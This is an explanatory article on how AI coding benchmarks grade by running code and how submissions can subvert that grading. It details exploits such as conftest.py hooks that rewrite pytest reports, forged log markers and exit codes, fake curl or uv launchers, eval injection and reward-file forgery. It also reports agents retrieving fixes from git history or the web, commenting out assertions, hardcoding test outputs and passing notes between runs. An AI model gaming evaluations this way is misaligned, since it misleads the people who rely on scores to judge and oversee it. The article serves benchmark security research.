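# Executable tests as an attack surface in AI evaluation, and grading without running code

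## How running code becomes a score

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with a fixed procedure for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models and agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal. The *submission* is what the model hands in for marking, which may be a program, a patch (a file that lists changes to existing code), a data file, or a whole altered computer environment. The *harness* is the software that sets up the task, runs the tests on the submission, reads the results and records a score. The *grader* is the part of the harness that assigns the *verdict*, which is the pass, fail or number given to one submission.

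Most coding benchmarks use *executable grading*, which means they run the submitted code and grade it by its behaviour. The submission therefore runs inside the grading procedure, where it can do things besides solving the task, such as writing files, printing text and changing the programs around it.

### From comparing text to running tests

Researchers used to score generated code mainly by comparing it with a reference solution. They looked for an exact match or computed a similarity score such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the word sequences that two texts share. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) points out that many varied programs can do exactly the same thing as the reference, yet they score lower in a text comparison because they look different. When the paper tested this on programs written by Codex,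 the model it introduced, the BLEU scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

Chen and colleagues instead used unit tests, small pieces of code that call a function with chosen inputs and check what it returns. Earlier work on turning pseudocode into programs had already used tests to judge code, as human developers had long done. Chen's team wrote 164 problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and released them as HumanEval. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, regardless of how it was written.

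Running untrusted code is risky, so they also built a sandbox, an enclosed environment for the generated programs. Its stated purpose was to stop those programs from altering the host machine, persisting on it, or stealing data from it or from the network. None of these aims concerns the score, and a sandbox can protect the machine well while doing very little to stop submitted code from tampering with the score.

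### One task from issue to verdict

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended executable grading from single functions to whole software projects. They started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They split each pull request into the changes to the test files and the remaining changes, which serve as the reference solution. They ran the tests before and after applying the reference solution and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

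One of these is matplotlib-24362. A user of Matplotlib, a plotting library, had reported that its `sharex` and `sharey` options accepted True and False but rejected 1 and 0, which Python programmers often use in their place. The call `plt.subplots(ncols=2, sharey=1)` stopped with an error. The model receives the text of this issue and the repository as it stood just before the maintainers' fix, but not the new tests.

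Claude 2, one of the models in the original experiments, submitted a patch that changed two lines so that the code also accepted the values 1 and 0. The maintainers' version instead treats anything that is not text as a true-or-false value. Comparing the text of the two patches would have penalised Claude 2 for the difference.

Two lists of tests determine the score instead. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference solution, so they check whether the issue is fixed. This task has one, `test_shared`. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass on both versions, so they check that nothing else has broken. This task has 39, all from the same test file. These proportions are typical of SWE-bench, where the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only one test checks whether the fix works.

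SWE-bench's documentation divides evaluation into setup, patch application, test execution, grading and reporting. The *Harness API*, the published reference for SWE-bench's current code, shows what happens at each stage.

**Setup.** The harness starts a fresh container from a ready-made image. A container is an enclosed environment that holds a program with the files and libraries it needs, and this one holds matplotlib at the right point in its history. Only the patch carries over from the agent's workspace, without any other files or processes the agent left there.

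**Patch application.** The harness copies the patch into the container and tries up to four commands to apply it, restoring a clean copy of the repository before each retry. The patch can edit existing files and add new ones anywhere in the project. If every command fails, the task counts as unresolved.

**Test execution.** Next the harness copies a shell script into the container and runs it under a time limit measured from outside the container. The script puts the benchmark's versions of the listed test files in place, overwriting any edits the submission made to them. (The 2023 procedure put the tests in place first and then applied the model's patch.) The script then prints a start marker, runs the test command, and prints an end marker followed by the command's exit code, which is zero for success and any other number for failure. For matplotlib, the test command starts pytest, the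 usual test runner for Python. Pytest loads the tests and the patched library into the same process, calls each test and prints a line with the result. The harness saves everything the script and the tests print in a log file.

The grader runs outside the container and uses only the log to reach a verdict. A parser, a short routine with text patterns suited to the project, converts the text between the two markers into a list of test names and results. For the jq project, for example, it looks for lines that begin with PASS or FAIL, followed by a colon and a name. If it finds no results between the markers, it searches the whole log.

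SWE-bench's developers note in a comment that a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines, and they use the exit code as a cross-check. If the test command exits with an error but the log shows no failed test, the grader rejects the log. The check catches only that contradiction, and the exit code itself reaches the grader as a printed line in the same log.

The score also depends on how the grader treats missing and skipped tests. A fail-to-pass test that is missing from the log, or that pytest skipped, counts as failed. The developers explain that otherwise a patch could make every such test skip and still score as a full solution. A skipped pass-to-pass test does not count against the patch. In a second mode, which the code lists for six JavaScript projects, a missing test counts as a success, so the grader has to check separately for signs that the tests ran at all.

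The harness records a task as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. Claude 2's patch passed all 40 tests. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks something else gets no credit.

### What the verdict rests on

Two terms from computer security help describe this procedure. The *trust boundary* separates the components the evaluator controls from those the model can alter. The *attack surface* consists of all the points where the submission or the agent can influence the grading other than by doing the task. The table lists what SWE-bench's grader relies on and who could have produced each item.

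| What the grader trusts | What it takes this to show | Who could have written or changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text and test files | Passing these tests means fixing this issue | GitHub users and project maintainers, who wrote them for other purposes |
| Container image | Every submission meets the same software | The benchmark's developers, using outside packages |
| Other files in the repository | The project behaves as its code says | The maintainers, and the submission |
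| Test runner and its settings | The listed tests run unaltered | The tool's developers, and the submission, through files that the runner loads |
| Result lines in the log | Each test passed or failed | The test runner, and any submitted code that prints |
| Start and end markers | Where the results begin and end | The evaluation script, and any submitted code that prints |
| Exit code | The test command found no failure | The test process, in which the submitted code also runs |
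| Running time | The tests finished within the limit | The harness holds the clock; the submission affects how long the tests take |
| Parser and lists of required tests | Which results count | The benchmark's developers, outside the container |

Of the items in the table, the verdict depends on the repository files, test runner, log and exit code, and submitted code can reach all of them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fault in SWE-bench to the evaluator's reliance on test output from inside a container whose contents the submitted patch can modify. The harness restores the listed test files but leaves any files the patch adds, so a patch can rewrite every result by adding a configuration file that pytest loads automatically.

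The fresh container shuts out whatever the agent did to its own machine, but the patch enters the container together with the tests, so the trust boundary is still inside the test run. The harness also compares the repository's files before and after the run and logs any differences, but these do not affect the verdict.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes each such dependency (tests, tools, files, reports) as a path from the agent's work to its score. It treats benchmarking as adversarial measurement, in which the agent being measured can tamper with the instrument. Claude 2's two-line patch to matplotlib did not tamper with anything, but the grader reads only the log, and a forged run can produce the same log as an honest one.

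### Cheating, validity and reproducibility

*Reward hacking* means raising the score in a way the evaluator did not intend, without doing the task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds that score better. A harness that grades code as pass or fail can supply the reward for this training as well as a benchmark score. If an attempt earns its reward through a loophole, training makes the model more likely to use that loophole again. An agent may therefore discover a weakness during an evaluation, or it may already have learned to exploit loopholes when it was trained on an earlier harness. NIST, the US standards institute, raises the second possibility in guidance from November 2025 and notes that developers have described reward hacking during training on coding tasks.

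The guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. It defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that undermines the validity of the measurement. Some of its examples come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers confirmed as solvable. Some agents commented out assertion checks so that unit tests would pass, and others installed a newer version of the code.

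CAISI's definition of cheating does not depend on whether the model broke an explicit rule, or whether it understood, or should have understood, that the evaluator would object. An agent that upgrades a package because engineers often do so, and thereby installs the finished fix, has cheated in this sense even if it believed the upgrade was allowed. CAISI means this as a judgement of the measurement rather than of the agent's conduct, because a pass obtained by downloading the fix is not evidence that the agent can repair the bug. Counting such passes would also penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions when others use loopholes. CAISI treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as a separate problem, and an important one for real-world use.

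*Validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability the evaluator says it measures. Cheating and mistakes in the tests both reduce it. A test can be so weak that it passes an incomplete fix, or so narrow that it rejects a correct one.

*Reproducibility* is the degree to which grading the same work again, elsewhere or later, gives the same verdict. SWE-bench's designers copied the source repositories so that later changes by the owners could not spoil a task, and in June 2024 they moved the whole harness into containers. The current code can also re-grade a submission from its saved log without starting a container. This repeats the reading of the log exactly, but doesn't show whether a new test run would produce the same log. Memory can run out or a network connection can fail during a run, and although the harness flags the signs of such faults, it still counts the task as unresolved.

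A score can be reproducible without being correct, since a patch that forges its test results may well receive the same false pass on every run and every machine.

### Grading without running the submission

In *non-executable grading*, nothing the model wrote runs between submission and verdict. The grader may compare a number with a stored answer, inspect a file, measure the submission against a reference, or have another language model read and mark it.

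The definition restricts only the grader, so the agent may still run code. An agent might write and run programs to analyse a dataset and then submit a single figure. If the grader only checks that figure, the grading is non-executable. In the matplotlib experiment, the researchers gave Claude 2 the relevant source files, and it wrote its patch in one reply without running anything. The grading was still executable because the harness ran the patch.

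Under the same definition, re-grading a SWE-bench submission from a saved log still counts as executable grading, since the log records a run of the submitted code. So does using a grader that is meant only to read answers but executes them by accident, for instance by passing the text to Python's `eval` function, which runs whatever expression it receives. Wang and colleagues count this accidental execution among the recurring flaws of agent benchmarks.

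Forbidding the agent to run code while it works would be a different measure, and a poor defence, because the harness would still run the submission and the attack surface inside the test container would remain. The benchmark would also stop measuring much of what software engineers do. Jimenez and colleagues suggested that models would benefit from an environment where they could try a fix against the existing tests before deciding whether to submit it.

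## How submitted code can forge its own result

An operating system gives all the code in a process, or running program, the same permissions. When a test runner loads a submitted library, the library's code runs inside the runner's process, so it can open the same files, print to the same output and end the process. In Python, it can also replace functions elsewhere in the program, including the test runner's own.

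Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used a typical grader of this kind to study how coding models learn to cheat. Their harness puts the model's main solution file and any auxiliary files in one directory, adds a test file and starts pytest. They call this grader leaky because pytest runs the model's code and also loads files that the model supplied. Such a file takes effect if it has the right name and location, even if no test calls it.

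Isolating the grader from the submission gives only partial protection. A submission that runs in a separate process cannot change the test runner's memory, but if they share a container, it may still be able to change the files and tools the runner uses. A grader outside the container is safe from both kinds of tampering, but it still has to read some output, which the submission may have written.

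Houlamy and colleagues compared where several widely used frameworks run their tests. In each framework, the scoring code measures results in a place that the agent's work can alter.

| Framework | Where the tests run | What the agent's work brings there |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | A fresh container | The patch, including new files |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long engineering tasks in code repositories) | A separate container for verification | The patch, including new files |
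| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks in a command-line terminal) | The container the agent worked in | Files, tools and processes the agent left |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | The machine the agent worked on | Whatever the agent left |
| METR Task Standard (a format for agent tasks) | The agent's container, under a separate user account | Whatever the account permissions let the agent change |
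| Inspect AI (the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software) | Usually the agent's sandbox, though the scorer runs outside it | Files, tools and processes the agent left |

### Six classes of attack

Houlamy and colleagues classify the known attacks by the evaluation property each one violates. An attack can belong to several classes.

| Attack class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Forged observations | The evaluator accepts a false report of success without checking it |
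| Tampering with acceptance checks | The agent changes the tests, the scoring code, or the tools and files they depend on |
| Cross-case interference | Something left over from one test changes the result of another |
| Malicious evidence | The submission's output exploits the program that reads or judges it |
| Disclosure of evaluation information | The agent obtains expected answers or hidden tests |
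| Access-policy misuse | The agent reaches places the task does not require, or misuses a service it may reach |

### Forged observations

Some graders check only the exit code, where zero means success. A submission can exploit this by exiting the process with code zero as soon as a test calls it. The run stops before pytest records a failed assertion, and the grader receives the same code that a full successful run would produce.

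The tests for Terminal-Bench's `custom-memory-heap-crash` task check a program's exit status and whether a memory checker finds errors. Houlamy and colleagues told an agent to attack the benchmark, and it made the program exit before reaching the code that crashes. The program passed because it exited cleanly and the memory checker found no errors.

Exiting early doesn't produce a pass if the grader requires a result for every required test, as SWE-bench's does in its normal mode. Wang and colleagues found that Terminal-Bench, by contrast, counted a task as solved if every result it had read was a pass, which is also true when there are no results. Graders can make this kind of mistake even when nobody is cheating. On one DeepSWE task, the tests crashed in five attempts by agents that were honestly trying to solve it, and the benchmark's grader still recorded passes.

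A submission can also print the missing results itself, since the log does not record which code printed a line. SWE-bench's grader reads the text from the first start marker to the next end marker and takes the first exit code anywhere in the log. The real end marker and exit code appear only after the tests have finished, so if submitted code prints fake ones during the tests, the grader finds the fakes first and uses them.

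Some harnesses read a score from a file instead of a log. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long programming tasks, runs the agent and then the grader in the same sandbox, and takes the score from a reward file in a fixed place. The exploit that Wang and colleagues describe writes a winning reward file while the agent is still working. If the test script stops early because of an error, nothing overwrites the false file and the harness reads it as the score. The exploit also replaces the Python program with a wrapper. If the script does finish, the wrapper writes the false score again when the script tries to calculate the real one.

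### The SWE-bench example in full

A harness can accept a forged report even if it uses a fresh container and restores its test files. In the task matplotlib-24362, for example, `plt.subplots(ncols=2, sharey=1)` stops with an error. A patch could leave Matplotlib's code unchanged and only add `conftest.py`, the configuration file that pytest loads automatically, at the top of the repository. Projects legitimately use such files for shared settings and *hooks*, functions that pytest calls at fixed points during a run.

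The harness restores only the test files that the maintainers changed in their own fix.

| Part of the repository | State when the tests start |
|---|---|
| Test files that the maintainers' fix changed | Restored to the benchmark's version |
| Matplotlib's own code | As the patch left it |
| Other test and configuration files | As the patch left them |
| New files, including `conftest.py` | Still there |

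The harness cannot simply discard the other changes, because an honest fix consists of changes to the project and may include new files.

Pytest now runs `test_shared`, the one test that checks the fix. Matplotlib still has the bug, so the call raises an error and the test fails. Pytest puts the outcome in a report and gives the report to the submitted hook before printing or counting the outcome. The hook changes the outcome from failed to passed and deletes the error message. Pytest then prints a PASSED line. The same happens for the other 39 tests, so pytest counts no failures and exits with code zero. The grader finds all 40 required passes and records the task as resolved.

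The test detected the bug and the parser read the log correctly, but submitted code could edit each result before pytest logged it. It was therefore a mistake to treat the log as a record of what the tests found.

Wang and colleagues also describe a cruder version, in which the hook runs while pytest is collecting the tests. It prints a PASSED line for each test and then empties the list, so none of them run. Pytest normally exits with a non-zero code when it has no tests to run, so SWE-bench's cross-check on the exit code should catch this version unless the submission also forges the exit code. The cross-check doesn't catch the hook that rewrites reports, because in that case the log and the exit code agree.

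Deleting every added `conftest.py` would block only one method of attack. The tests also load the patched library into pytest's process, where the library's code could interfere with the reports. The problem is not limited to Python. In SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark that covers several languages, Wang and colleagues got the same effect in Go with a function that runs automatically when the test program loads its package.

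### Tampering with acceptance checks

Python lets programmers define what "equal" means for a new type of object. A submission can therefore return an object that counts as equal to anything, and a test that compares it with the expected value will pass whatever the right answer was. This works without changing the test, because the comparison runs code that came with the submission. Hu and colleagues audited the leaky grader with a stricter one that avoided this problem by turning the returned value into text before comparing it. Houlamy and colleagues note that agents have used the trick in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

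A submission can also alter the function that makes the comparison. In one set of tasks in NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, the grader runs the model's code inside its own process. Wang and colleagues patched the benchmark to detect and undo changes to the grader's own functions. They then got past the patch with one line of submitted code. That line changed a comparison function in an outside library that the grader used, so that any two network graphs counted as the same.

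When an agent and the tests share a container, the agent can replace a tool the tests need without changing the tests themselves. Terminal-Bench's test script first downloads the installer for uv, a program that manages Python packages, and then uses uv to launch pytest. Wang and colleagues' exploit replaces curl, the standard download program, while the agent is working. When the test script tries to download the uv installer, the fake curl supplies a different installer, which installs a fake launcher. The launcher detects the call to pytest, prints passing results, writes a passing score to the reward file and exits with code zero. The harness copies the genuine tests into the container after the agent finishes, but pytest never runs them.

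SWE-bench Pro exposes more to submitted code than SWE-bench does, because its parser sits in the same container as the tests. A submitted `conftest.py` can overwrite the parser before any test runs. Wang and colleagues wrote a replacement that searches the project for anything that looks like a test name and reports each one as passed. The replacement works without a list of the required tests, because the grader checks only that those tests are among the ones reported as passed, and extra names don't affect the result.

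### Cross-case interference

Houlamy and colleagues found their example of this class while studying Terminal-Bench. The task `polyglot-c-py` requires a program that works both as Python and as C. The tests run the program as Python, then run the compiled C program in the same environment, and check what each prints.

A submission can contain working Python code and C code that prints nothing. When the first test runs the Python code, that code prints the right answer and also replaces the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer. The next test runs the replacement instead of the submitted C code, and it passes. Both programs really print the output being checked, and no checks have been removed from either test.

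The attack works only if the Python side runs before the test of the C side. It can work entirely inside the container, so a fresh container for each submission would not help if all of that submission's tests still shared it. Any benchmark that runs several cases in one environment is vulnerable, whether the first case leaves behind a file, a running process or a stored result.

### Malicious evidence

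Even a grader that runs elsewhere has to process whatever the submission returns. Houlamy and colleagues made a mistake in handling this output in SplitBench, their grading framework. For one task, the grader used a number from the submission's output to decide how much memory to reserve, so a submission that reported a huge number could have used up all the memory of the machine running the grader. They also point to older graders for programming competitions, which faced submissions that filled the disk or produced enormous output when compiled.

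A submission can sometimes avoid a failing result by crashing the grader, because some harnesses do not count a missing score as a failure. MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle machine-learning competitions, catches any error during scoring and returns no score. According to Wang and colleagues, later parts of the harness then log the run as non-failing. A submission can trigger such an error with a file that passes the format check but contains values the scoring formula cannot handle.

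The most serious form occurs when the grader runs the submitted text as code. In AgentBench's database tasks, if the agent's final answer starts and ends with square brackets, the grader passes it to Python's `eval` function to convert it to a list. But `eval` also runs any command inside the list, and Wang and colleagues used one to replace the grader's comparison function with one that always reports a match. That answer and every later one passed, so this is also a case of cross-case interference.

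OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software in a virtual machine, had the same weakness in a less obvious place. For one task, the grader read the desktop's list of favourite applications from the virtual machine and ran it as Python on its own machine. The agent controlled the list, so it could replace the application names with a command that overwrote the scores of all the other tasks.

### Disclosure and access-policy misuse

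The last two classes are access to the expected answers and access to the network. An agent that finds the answers can copy them instead of forging a result. Network access can also lead to the answers, and it can connect runs that the evaluator believes are separate. Houlamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, where agents had access to a mirror site for software packages. Some used its shared login details to set up a message board and pass notes between runs. A list of permitted sites would not have stopped them, because the mirror was on it.

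### Timers and precomputed results

Some benchmarks measure how fast a program runs as well as whether its output is right. The grader reads the clock before and after calling the submitted function, then checks the output. If this all runs in one process, submitted code can replace the clock function with one that reports a shorter time. It can also move work outside the measured interval, for instance by calculating results when the grader loads the file, before the clock starts.

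Submitted code can also forge its running time on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU *kernel* is a function that runs on the GPU, and the main program normally hands it over and carries on without waiting for the result. To time the kernel fairly, the grader has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. If the grader omits this step, or submitted code has replaced the function that does the waiting, the measured time covers little more than the handover. Wang and colleagues list KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels, among the sources of reported reward hacking they reviewed for their taxonomy.

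A submission can also skip the computation. A grader compares the output with a correct answer, which it may calculate before it calls the submission. Python lets a function inspect the functions that called it, along with their variables. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model used this method to fetch the answer the scorer had already calculated. In a speed test, the trick would give a correct output in almost no time. A tamper-proof timer outside the container would not expose it, because the submission really would be that fast.

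The `cancel-async-tasks` task in Terminal-Bench is a simpler example. The agent has to write code that runs several jobs and handles their cancellation. The tests check the printed lines and the timing for one fixed set of jobs. An attacking agent passed with code that printed the expected lines without running the jobs.

When the score is written to a file, an agent can forge it without tampering with the timer. The false reward file exploit works on FrontierSWE's task of optimising a system that runs AI models, as it does on the other tasks. This task and several others also skip some of their anti-cheating checks if a certain marker file exists, apparently to accommodate the benchmark's own reference solution. The exploit creates that file, which goes undetected because the search meant to catch it ignores hidden files.

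Houlamy and colleagues left the timing problem unsolved. Their framework accepts only results that a trusted grader can check independently, which rules out speeds reported from an environment the submission controls. They excluded four Terminal-Bench tasks because each set a speed target.

### Eight design flaws behind the attacks

Wang and colleagues classify the same problems by their cause. They reviewed reported cases of reward hacking, looked for the design flaw behind each, and arrived at eight classes, V1 to V8. The classes guide BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for flaws and build working exploits.

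The six attack classes describe an attacker's actions, and V1 to V8 are flaws the benchmark's designers left in it, so one flaw can allow several kinds of attack. The last column below is an inference from the two sets of definitions.

| Flaw class | Meaning | Attack classes it opens |
|---|---|---|
| V1 Isolation failure | Agent and evaluator share an environment or a process | Tampering with acceptance checks, forged observations, cross-case interference |
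| V2 Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Disclosure of evaluation information |
| V3 Remote code execution into the evaluator | The evaluator runs text or data the agent controls | Malicious evidence, which then allows tampering |
| V4 Prompt injection of a model judge | The submission contains instructions addressed to the judge | Malicious evidence |
| V5 Weak string matching | The scorer accepts answers that merely contain the right text | None: a weak test |
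| V6 Evaluation logic gaps | The scorer skips checks, or awards credit when an error occurs | Mostly none, but malicious evidence where bad output triggers the gap |
| V7 Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator relies on logs or files the agent could have written | Forged observations |
| V8 Excessive permissions | The agent has rights the task does not need | Access-policy misuse; makes the other attacks worse |

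V5 and much of V6 have no counterpart among the six attack classes. Houlamy and colleagues treat a test that is too weak as the task author's responsibility and outside the scope of a secure grader, whereas Wang and colleagues count anything that lets an agent score without doing the task. Conversely, the attack class of cross-case interference has no matching flaw class. It fits best under V1, but the usual remedy for V1, separating the agent from the evaluator, would not have stopped the Python side of `polyglot-c-py` from replacing the C program.

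The eight classes also overlap. Wang and colleagues label the SWE-bench exploit V7 in their overview, V1 when illustrating the classes, and both V6 and V7 in their detailed account. All three labels fit because the submitted hook runs in the same process as the tests, the grader relies on the resulting log, and the grader's rules for reading that log are lenient.

V8 rarely breaks a benchmark on its own, and Wang and colleagues rate it by what it adds to other flaws. The program that runs AgentBench's database tasks has full administrator rights inside its container and access to the control channel for all containers on the host machine, though the tasks need neither. Combined with the `eval` flaw, these privileges would let a submitted answer take over the host as well as change the score.

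## Passing the tests without doing the task

An incorrect submission can pass without tampering with the test harness. Tests try a program on a limited number of inputs, and many wrong programs give the right output for all of them. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests try 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that accepts every year divisible by four passes, although it wrongly accepts 1900. A function that accepts only 2000 and 2024 also passes.

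An agent might instead find a correct leap-year function online and copy it. The copied code does the task, so the passing verdict is correct, but it doesn't show that the agent could have written the code itself. Extra tests would catch the two wrong functions but not the copied one. Blocking internet access could prevent the copying, but the two wrong functions would still pass.

### Finding the answer

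The fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks are public, and sometimes the agent's workspace contains a copy of the fix.

Git, the version-control system most software projects use, stores a project's history in a hidden folder of the repository. In some benchmark containers, this history also contained commits (saved sets of changes) made after the bug report, including the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run on bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages, in a harness that kept the full history. The bug description suggested a regression, meaning that an earlier version had worked. Before editing any code, the agent searched the history for the issue number with one `git log` command and read the commit it found. With a regression, an older commit may also contain the answer, so deleting only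 the commits made after the bug report may not be enough.

Agents with internet access can look up the answers. CAISI allowed this access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install packages, and found that OpenAI's o3 downloaded the current version of the function it was supposed to repair. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles where the solver has to find a secret string, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the string's format and submitted the match. NIST also cites a finding by Scale AI, another evaluator, that blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks in question, lowered models' performance by about 15%.

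The answer may also be in a file that nobody thought to remove. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file. *Recall, not reasoning*, by the software security company Endor Labs, describes a run in which the prompt forbade recovering the patch from git history or a web search. Claude Opus 4.8 found an already fixed copy of the library installed in the workspace and read the working function there.

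Expected values can leak too. METR described a model that read the scorer's answer from computer memory. An agent that has the expected values can pass the tests without writing the fix. In one run at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, an agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message into its code.

### Cursor's measurement

That run comes from a study of how much retrieval adds to scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a language model audit 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max (Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting) on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the git history.

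Cursor then repeated the evaluation in a strict harness that replaced the git history with a single commit while the agent worked and blocked all network access except to a list of package registries.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
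| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of the 87 points that Opus 4.8 Max scored on SWE-bench Pro, or 63%, but its score fell by only 14 points in the strict harness. If that harness really stopped retrieval, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, so the 63% figure overstates how much of the score was undeserved.

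These measurements come from Cursor, which sells a model that competes with others in the table, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result unfavorable to the company. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. The strict harness also blocks honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so part of the drop may not be due to copying. It may also still let agents obtain the fix, since CAISI's agents had used package managers to install newer versions of the code. The results depend on the prompt too, as Jain saw more attempts to cheat when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

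Independent evidence supports part of the effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, reports that later commits in the public SWE-bench Pro containers inflate pass rates by up to 6.9% for the models affected. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found later commits in some SWE-bench Multilingual containers too. SWE-bench's developers have since removed these commits from their own images, but Cursor's copies were older.

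### Closing the leaks

An agent can find the same fix through web search or git history, so *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* warns that disabling only one of them is not enough. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) restricts both by banning web retrieval and the commands `git log` and `git show`. If an agent's settings cannot block the commands, the evaluators search the record of the run afterwards and count a successful run as failed if either command appears. The web ban also prevents the agent from reading pages linked in some issue descriptions. Searching for only two commands could miss other ways of reading the git history.

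Removing the information is safer than forbidding its use, as the run with the installed library copy shows. But a model may also have memorised a public fix during training, which changing the container can't undo.

### Fitting the tests

An agent that cannot find the solution can still write code that fits the tests better than the task. CAISI asked o4-mini to fix a bug in which an assertion (a check that stops the program when a condition is false) failed because some keys and values overlapped. The issue suggested removing the duplicates. The model commented out the assertion instead, and its patch passed the tests. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by fitting its code to the tests in ways like this. It found no such cases among the other four models it checked.

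*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more blatant example. A task required a compressed snapshot, but the tests checked only that it was smaller than another one. The submitted code cut bytes off the end of the snapshot until it was small enough, leaving a file that no program could decompress.

Many failures of this kind are just unfinished work. In a SWE-bench Pro task, the music server Navidrome had to store the locations of each album's image files in its database. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that found the images but never created the database column to hold their locations. The one required test checked only whether the server found a file called `cover.jpg`, so the patch passed.

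### SpecBench: measuring the gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents fit their code to the tests they can see. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite, which it can run as often as its budget allows. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time. A held-out suite, which the agent never sees, tests the features in combination.

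For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A held-out test would use all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both suites. The *reward hacking gap* is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate:

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

Here is an invented example with 50 visible and 80 held-out tests.

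| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 of 50 (98%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 33 points |
| B | 45 of 50 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) | 5 points |
| C, which does not run | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 points |

Program B is better than program A, even though A has the best visible score. Program C has no gap between its visible and held-out scores but is useless, so the gap means little without the held-out score.

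The largest gaps appeared on the largest tasks. In the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so the gap in a typical run would not necessarily grow by that much. Code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests for single features.

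In their most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a C "compiler" that didn't compile anything. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler already on the machine, and saved the outputs. It then wrote a 2,900-line table linking a fingerprint of each program to its output. When given one of those programs, the "compiler" looked up the output and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

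Codex was working inside AIDE, a search program that prompts an agent for many versions and develops the ones that score best. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE compared versions only by their scores on the visible tests, so it chose the lookup table.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote a separate routine for each feature, and the routines could not work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns brought in from a second table. That program was unfinished rather than an exploit, but either can produce a gap between visible and held-out scores. On EvilGenie, another benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, model judges detected reward hacking better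 than held-out tests did.

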